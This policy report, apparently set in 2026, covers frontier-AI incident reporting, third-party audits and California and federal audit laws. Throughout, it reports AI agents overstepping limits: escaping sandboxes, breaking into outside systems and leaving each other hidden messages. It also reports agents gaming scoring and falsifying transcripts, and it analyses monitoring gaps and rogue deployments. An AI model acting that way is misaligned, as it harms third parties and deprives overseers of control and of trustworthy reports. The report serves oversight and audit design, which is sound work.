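CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers may hesitate to report harm for fear of damaging their reputations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Google's staff knew by July that Gemini had broken into three companies but did not consider this worth disclosing. A developer judging its own incidents under SB 53 could reach the same conclusion in good faith.

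The law protects whistleblowers, penalizes misleading statements, and lets members of the public report incidents to the state. These measures help only if somebody knows what happened, and Anthropic's staff did not know about its earliest intrusion for about three months. The deadlines in California and New York don't start until a developer finds something, so a company that never searches its records has little to report. The EU code addresses this better by requiring developers to look for incidents, though it would be stronger if it specified regular searches of their own test logs.

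A wide definition has the opposite problem of producing too many reports. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) compares it to a company whose security team wastes time on unnecessary alarms. The tests of summer 2026 roughly show how many reports there could be. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, and Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. At the institute's rate, Anthropic would have had about 22,000 events to report, compared with the six runs in which Claude broke into real systems.

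The true figure would probably be far lower, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. But even a tenth of the estimate would exceed the 1,000 reports a year that O'Brien and colleagues thought a clearinghouse with 15 staff could handle.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Those summaries could also include a count of attempted escapes and a description of the worst ones, so officials wouldn't need a separate urgent report for every near miss. Break-ins to other people's systems are much rarer, and developers could be required to report them within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.

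Keeping incident reports secret makes developers more willing to file them and keeps details of unfixed flaws from attackers. California exempts the reports from public-records requests because its legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Legislators can receive the reports, but their copies may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025).

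CSET accepts that some reports need careful handling but sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information. Outsiders can't respond to dangers they don't know about, and too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. California's anonymised summary is a compromise, though perhaps an awkward one, because so few companies train models of this size. The summary may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid revealing which developer it describes.

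Delaying publication of an incident report would often work better than keeping it secret permanently. Once the developer has fixed the flaw and the victims have secured their systems, most of the security reasons for withholding the report no longer apply. The remaining reasons are mainly embarrassment and trade secrets, and the state could remove the trade secrets before publishing.

Victims should learn of an incident before a report on it is published. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to federal and state agencies but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't require anyone to tell the organisation whose systems a model entered. Anthropic began contacting its victims within days, but OpenAI didn't tell Australia about the Medicare breach until the month after discovering it.

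## What a third-party audit can and cannot establish

An incident report covers only what a developer has noticed. A third-party audit can help officials judge whether the developer would notice a break-in. The auditor checks claims, such as "our hacking tests have no internet access", against evidence that the public can't see.

### How an audit differs from other checks

A third-party audit has to be independent, apply a stated standard and draw on non-public information. If the auditor isn't independent, the developer is in effect assessing itself. Without a stated standard, nobody can say whether the result is good enough. An auditor with only public information can test the finished product but can't see how the developer runs its models internally.

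People often use "audit" loosely for other kinds of check.

| Check | What it establishes | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Whether a developer's claims and controls hold up against a standard | Outsiders use internal records and their own tests to check that hacking tests are cut off from the internet |
| Evaluation | What a model can do or tends to do | ExploitGym measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks |
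| Red-teaming | Whether someone playing the attacker can defeat a safeguard | A tester tries to get harmful actions past the software that monitors agents |
| Compliance review | Whether a company has met a legal duty | A lawyer checks that a developer sent California its incident reports within 15 days |
| Certification | Whether an authorised body will vouch that a company meets a standard | An accredited firm issues a certificate for a data centre's access controls |
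| Investigation | What happened in a particular incident, and why | Outside researchers work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |

An auditor may use some of the other checks. Red-teaming is often the best way to test a claim about a sandbox, and an audit may end in a certificate. But a good result on one check is little evidence about the others. For example, ExploitGym could have measured the models' hacking skill perfectly while those models were leaving the sandbox.

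### What auditors examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how audits of frontier developers could work. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what staff use it for, and how people make decisions about safety. The risks it lists include deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, and theft of models or data.

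The scope is this wide because an accurate finding about one part of a company may not hold for the company as a whole. A developer usually has many models in use at once, so the public chatbot may be well protected while staff run an unreleased model with weaker safeguards. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out once someone connects it to other tools. Protecting the customer service also doesn't stop thieves from copying the model from a poorly guarded training server. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model in a test environment that no customer ever saw.

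At a minimum, auditors need to query the model through the developer's interface without tight query limits. Deeper audits require versions of the model with the safeguards removed, internal risk assessments, records of past incidents and of how the developer used its computing power, and interviews with staff. Auditors can protect the developer's secrets by working on its premises or on devices it controls, but the developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare its models for them. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions.

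### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much weight an audit's conclusions can bear.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; practice that differs from the documents |
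| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the system's internals, sample logs, incident records and interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
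| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At level 1 the auditor must largely rely on it. At level 2 the auditor bases most conclusions on evidence it has gathered, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. Level 4 draws on arms control and is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat.

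Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They very loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top levels would cost several million dollars a year.

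A typical level 1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This does not establish that the model or the company is safe, although an official could easily read it that way. It also provides no evidence about whether the company's sandbox works.

Findings also go out of date, because a developer might loosen a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A yearly or half-yearly review may be enough for matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a test. A new release or a serious incident should prompt another review, and software would have to monitor the settings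 that change from day to day.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors work in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as the developer's own risk staff. They would check whether the developer monitors its internal agents properly and whether anyone acts on the alerts in time. They would also test what the agents can reach and whether the models behave as the developer intended.

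An assessor working inside a company can test its live systems rather than a copy. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring. The monitors covered agents running in Claude Code but missed other agents and the helpers an agent can start to do part of its work. A small configuration change could remove an agent's activity from monitoring entirely. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

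That visit was embedded but not continuous, and a six-day visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in wasn't continuous either. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to remain in place and publish detailed findings at least every quarter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

OpenAI's failed repair of the package service most clearly shows the benefit of keeping auditors in place. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day the agents had a new message board. An auditor who left on 6 July could in good faith have recorded a successful repair, but one who was still there on 8 July could have tested it. Resident assessors also already know the systems when something goes wrong and don't have to negotiate access during an incident.

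The arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. Assessors will overhear commercial secrets, and staff who feel watched may move awkward conversations to channels the assessors can't see. After months in the same office, assessors may also be reluctant to criticise people they have come to know, though this depends partly on who employs the assessors. Nevertheless, by September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic had promised assessors ongoing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised them access like an employee's.

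### What outside assessors have found

The widest outside assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models in their own work. The companies also answered a long questionnaire.

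METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

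The evidence on motive came from incidents in which agents had misbehaved. METR charted each one by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents given hard tasks routinely cheated or overstepped to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

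These incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. METR took them from the companies' public reports, private disclosures and its own tests, so the collection leaves out anything a company missed or kept to itself. The hands-on test of monitoring took place only at Anthropic. METR had to rely on the companies' word for some other points, including that they had not deliberately trained models to make their reasoning look readable.

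The findings also went out of date quickly. The assessment covered February and March, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and METR published the assessment on 19 May. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked the package service and begun leaving messages there. METR had judged that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, because models at the time had to write out their reasoning on hard problems, but recent models are harder to monitor.

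METR's main conclusion is still largely right. The OpenAI agents were not quite a rogue deployment, since staff had started them for a test, but they did cooperate for weeks on things nobody had authorised. Their actions were mostly aimed at beating the scoring, which fits METR's findings about motive. The weak point is that METR's reassurance depended on the company actively investigating, which OpenAI mostly wasn't doing until July.

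A later assessment was limited in a different way, by redaction. From August to October 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using internal data and staff interviews. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated they were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had the right to redact the published version, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

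Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold them from the public, but it is a weaker one for withholding them from a government. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full text in some cases.

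### A standard to check against

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISI (under its new name) published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

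NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt and no outside system is involved. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff had seen by 26 May would almost certainly count. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

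Many of the practices translate easily into something an auditor could test. The right-hand column below gives one possible check for each.

| Recommended practice | How an auditor might check it |
|---|---|
| Let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway | From inside the sandbox, try an address that isn't on the list |
| Confine communication between agents to intended channels | Run two test agents and see whether one can leave a message for the other |
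| Build ways to stop agents quickly | Order a stop without notice and time it |
| Set criteria for how severe an incident is | Give on-call staff an old alert and compare their rating with the written criteria |
| Place decoys that reveal agents outside their bounds | Touch a decoy and see whether the alert reaches a person |
| Before a restart, confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown controls work | Pick a past restart and ask for the records |

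The last three draw partly on the later practices, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that developers have independent auditors examine their controls and monitoring.

Other parts are too vague to audit as written. Under them, developers should use a strict list of approved addresses "where possible" and follow "good engineering practices", so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same company. An auditor would first have to agree on more exact criteria with the developer, for example that every hacking test has such a list and that a senior manager signs off any exception.

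A developer could also meet the standard and leave its potential victims no better prepared. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices address only the organisations running the agents, and that they exclude agents acting on an attacker's hidden instructions because those count as instructed. His company sells security to the organisations he is worried about, but he is right on both points. An auditor who wanted to cover hijacked agents would need another standard.

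On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on a model's instructions or built-in safeguards. That advice would have been useful to Anthropic and Irregular, because Claude was told their test environment was closed off when it wasn't.

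### An audit in June 2026

Suppose an auditor had arrived at OpenAI for a two-week visit on 8 June 2026, almost five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The October guidance didn't exist yet, but the ordinary security principles behind it did. The agents had been using the package service as a message board for about three weeks, and a team at OpenAI already knew that some of them had reached the internet.

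A document review would have started with network diagrams, monitoring policies and incident records. The diagrams should have shown that the sandbox depended on a package service with its own route to the internet, a good reason to look more closely. The policies might have shown that the monitors that read models' reasoning didn't run on the hacking tests. Charnock and colleagues say this gap is why those monitors missed the attack.

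An auditor relying on overall figures could easily have missed the gap. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but even a share that small can include the most dangerous tests. The most useful document would have been a record of what the team had seen by 26 May, if one existed and the auditor was allowed to read it. Asking staff whether any agent had ever reached the internet might have worked just as well.

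A technical test of the sandbox could have found the escape route. Ordinary scanning software looks for known flaws, so it would probably have missed the flaw in the package service, which OpenAI reported to the maker only in July. A better test would have put a capable agent in a sealed copy of the environment and told it to escape. OpenAI's agents had already escaped, so the same model would probably have done it again, given time. But the first attempt, on 8 May, had failed, and later agents could build on each other's work, so the sandbox might have passed a short test with a single agent.

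An auditor with continuous access to the logs would have had the most chances to notice a problem, provided they stayed into July. They could have seen the messages between agents, the forbidden connections, the alert of 27 June and the crash of 4 July. OpenAI's staff had the same information and let the tests continue. An outside auditor might have done the same, or might have asked why agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages.

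The logs were also unreliable. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts and that agents had falsified commands or results in roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed. The auditor would have needed to check the transcripts against records from a network gateway that the agents couldn't alter. Reading everything would also have been expensive. Investigators later spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of some 1,300 transcripts and the message board.

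| Weakness | Paper review | Technical test | Continuous log access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox relied on a service with a route to the internet | Likely | Likely | Yes, once agents used it |
| Unknown flaw in that service | No | Probably, with a capable agent and enough time | Only after agents exploited it |
| Agents could leave each other messages | Unlikely | Only if the test looked for it | Probably |
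| Reasoning monitors didn't cover hacking tests | If the policy recorded the gap | If the tester checked for alerts | Probably |
| Staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue | Only from incident records or interviews | No | Probably |
| Second way out, found in July | No | Perhaps | Only once agents used it |

These answers are judgements made with hindsight, and a real auditor would have had hundreds of other things to check. OpenAI would also have had to act on the findings. Even so, combining the methods looks much stronger than using any one of them, because the tester would have known from the documents to check the package service, and the logs would have shown whether the repair worked.

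### What no audit can show

No audit can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since a test that finds none is only weak evidence. Higher assurance levels are of limited help here because the top levels are mainly designed to uncover what a company is hiding, and they can't reveal what the company itself doesn't know.

An auditor also cannot vouch for a model that doesn't exist yet. After an update, someone has to check whether the earlier findings still apply. Auditors can examine how a developer decides that an update is safe. This provides useful evidence about the next update, but a careful process can still produce a bad result. Resident assessors would shorten the period of uncertainty after each update but not eliminate it.

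Finally, an audit covers only what the developer controls. Brundage and colleagues designed their framework mainly for models whose parameters are secret. An auditor could check how a developer tested a model before release, but not what an attacker does with a copy of an open-weight or stolen model. Even a flawless audit of Anthropic would have covered only part of the South Korean bank attacks, because the attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model.

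## Who appoints, pays and acts on the auditor

An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 might well have found that agents were getting onto the internet. That finding could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face only if the auditor had reported it plainly and someone had made OpenAI act on it. An auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften bad news. OpenAI's own staff already knew about the internet access and let the tests continue, so an auditor's report to them might have changed nothing. An audit's value therefore depends on independence, meaning that the company can't reward or punish the auditor for the result, and on consequence, meaning that a bad finding leads to action.

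### Pressure on evaluators

Developers currently decide which outside auditors get access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard much the same from other evaluators. She asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

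Evaluators may also need the company's resources. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied, free of charge, the AI analysis used in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The model that did the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI could have limited the investigation by supplying less, though this doesn't show that the findings were biased.

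Auditors also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are, auditors' interviews would be less useful, even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed the employees.

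More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A second group could expose a report that was too favorable to the company, but the company would still choose both.

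### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. A separate technical team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

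Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

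Plants in the reformed system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment changed appointment, payment and re-checking together, so it can't show which had the largest effect. It also depended on a regulator whose powers included closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity. Plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to read the more honest reports and act on them.

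### How far Gujarat carries over to AI companies

A central fund would be fairly easy to copy. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

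But a fund wouldn't guarantee access, and the need for access is the source of the pressure that Saurous described. A Gujarat auditor needed little more than entry to the plant and a measuring device, while an AI auditor needs internal records and unreleased models. The law would have to give an assigned auditor a right to see them.

Random assignment would be weaker with so few companies and evaluators. If five developers shared four qualified evaluators, each developer would have a one-in-four chance of drawing the same evaluator two years running, and would probably know all four within a few years. An evaluator might still hope for a job at one of the companies. But random assignment would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator that criticized it, which may be the most important benefit.

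Re-checking is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Two teams can measure the same chimney against the same numerical limit a few weeks apart. An AI model may have changed by then, and even if it hasn't, two competent teams might get different results. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test groups of agents instead of single models.

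A second team could still re-check simple facts, such as whether a hacking test can reach the internet or whether an alert reaches the person on call. If auditors knew that somebody would repeat one in five of these checks, they would have a good reason not to take the company's word for any of them. This would make false or careless statements about controls much riskier for the auditor, though it wouldn't settle whether a model is safe.

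### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Someone who only measures a model's hacking skill probably won't have to register, since that isn't a check on the company's controls.

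Auditors may not examine their own work, or audit a company if they have a financial or business interest that could impair their judgement. An ordinary fee doesn't count. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a major role at the company in the subject of the audit.

Moving from the audit firm to the company is easier. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company only while they are working on its audit, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

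The audit report must describe the deficiencies and any material gaps in the evidence, but the auditor doesn't have to give it to anyone except the company. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration and face action by the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no penalty for a developer that neither discloses nor acts on an unfavorable report.

SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, or verifiers. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for their expertise and independence. A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature, but it doesn't have to report its findings.

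The law gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit, because the audit can count in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have made certification first a defence against liability, then grounds for presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the final version, an audit against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm.

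This weakens the incentive to seek an audit but also makes an easily obtained certificate less valuable. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. In a case like that, the developer could cite a good audit, and the plaintiff could cite faults the auditor found that the developer hadn't fixed. Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear, and it may stay unclear until a court interprets it.

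### The governor's order and the November proposal

Newsom moved the deadlines forward by executive order on 18 September. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and must also open the register that year. Mondaq's summary gives two deadlines for the register, 1 May and 1 December.

The order also called for advice on going further. The Government Operations Agency wrote a report with help from the state's emergency office and four outside experts, and Newsom released it on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the experts, who include Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. In 2023, she and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system of licensed private regulators.

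The report recommends compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Companies would still pay the verifiers' fees, plus a surcharge to fund a public computing service.

Verifiers would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order an immediate shutdown given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

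None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted bills and that he wanted them passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. If they run out of time, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

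### The federal bills and other states

The FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest developers across the US. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by their finances over the previous three years.

A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, and would have to publish a redacted report. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's protections are good enough. This judgement is more valuable than the audit because a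 company can fully comply with a weak framework.

An auditor can check whether a sandbox is closed, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model's protections are good enough. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The auditor might then have to compare a small chance of a disaster with the benefits of faster medical research, and the developer would have an incentive to overestimate those benefits.

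The bill tries to keep verifiers independent partly through licensing. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, although neither could hold a financial interest in the other.

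CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and thought related AI bills might reach a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

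Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill would register evaluators with the Commerce Department and provide for an alert within 72 hours, but the government would need a court order to pause a model.

Some states have acted in the meantime. Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing for auditors, so a bill could follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on auditing frontier developers for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of their targets, and the act would probably also block California's November proposal.

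The table compares three of the designs with the reformed system in Gujarat.

| | California's 2026 laws | California's November proposal | FRONTIER Act, for very large developers | Gujarat's reformed audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one | Possibly the state | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, plus a surcharge | The developer | A central fund |
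| What access? | Whatever the developer agrees to | Enough access to models for continuing assessment | Unredacted records at any time | Plant visits to measure emissions |
| Who sees the report? | The developer | State regulators, unredacted | The Commerce Department, under rules yet to come | The pollution regulator |
| What follows a bad finding? | Recommendations to the developer | A shutdown order in an emergency | Corrective action; suspension if a catastrophe is imminent | Possible closure, or loss of water and power |

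### What a bad finding would lead to

Suppose each design had been in force in June 2026 and the auditor at OpenAI had found agents using the internet without permission. Under California's two laws, OpenAI would have received a report if it had hired an auditor. The state would have learned of the finding only if OpenAI chose to share the report.

OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so it would have had a verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says a verifier must refer a model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. Disobeying the suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

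Those are strong powers, but they would probably have stayed unused, because the bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53, and some unauthorised internet access doesn't obviously threaten harm on that scale. The verifier would have recommended a repair instead. Regulations that haven't been written yet will determine how firmly the government could insist on such a repair.

California's November proposal fits the case better because the state would receive the finding and could act on a serious risk of losing human control. Officials could have argued that agents ignoring their network limits posed such a risk. The least restrictive remedy would have been to stop only the hacking tests.

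Anthropic's draft would have required the government to persuade a judge before pausing anything. Court approval protects a company from an official with a grudge, which is a real concern after the government's disputes with Anthropic. But it could take too long. Only four days passed between the restart of OpenAI's tests in July and the break-in at Hugging Face. An order that took effect immediately, with a court hearing a few days later, would offer much the same protection without the delay.

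In most cases like this one, the useful power would be much smaller than a shutdown. An official could order the company to repair a named fault by a set date and keep one test closed until the auditor had checked the repair. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps early. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

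### Conflicts of interest and capture

Most of these designs let developers pick from a market of auditors, and critics expect that market to reward leniency. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to another agency. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten them.

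Fathom answers that verifiers will compete under licences that the government can revoke when their work fails in practice. This helps only if officials are willing to revoke them. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and there are even fewer qualified AI evaluators. The accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Letting the state assign verifiers seems a better remedy, because a developer could no longer switch to another one.

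Assigning auditors wouldn't prevent capture, in which the people who write and apply the rules come to share the industry's view of them. SB 813 requires the working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Excluding these engineers would probably make the standards worse, because they know things about the models that nobody else does. The groups must also include AI safety experts, but companies can usually send more people to more meetings.

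Publishing results would make capture easier to spot. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report on the verifiers' independence, but only once a year, which is useful but slow.

People also disagree about whether legal duties improve audits. CDT's Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent audits that are merely for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views, because audits there were already compulsory but were mostly useless until the auditors' incentives changed.

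While AB 1405 was before the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce called it premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register would encourage inconsistent audits, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the state to develop criteria. But the register could still open before there is agreement on what a good audit of a frontier developer looks like, and some customers will take registration as a mark of quality despite the disclaimer on the state's website.

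### Smaller firms and everyday harms

Audits can also protect large companies from competition if smaller rivals can't afford them. Bogen and her colleagues at CDT call this a risk of "regulatory moats", and OpenAI's support for compulsory audits does little to ease that concern.

An audit fee would take a much larger share of a small company's spending than of a large one's. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years has averaged about $333 million a year, so even a $600,000 audit would take only about 0.2% of its annual AI spending. For a start-up spending $5 million a year, a $300,000 audit would take 6%.

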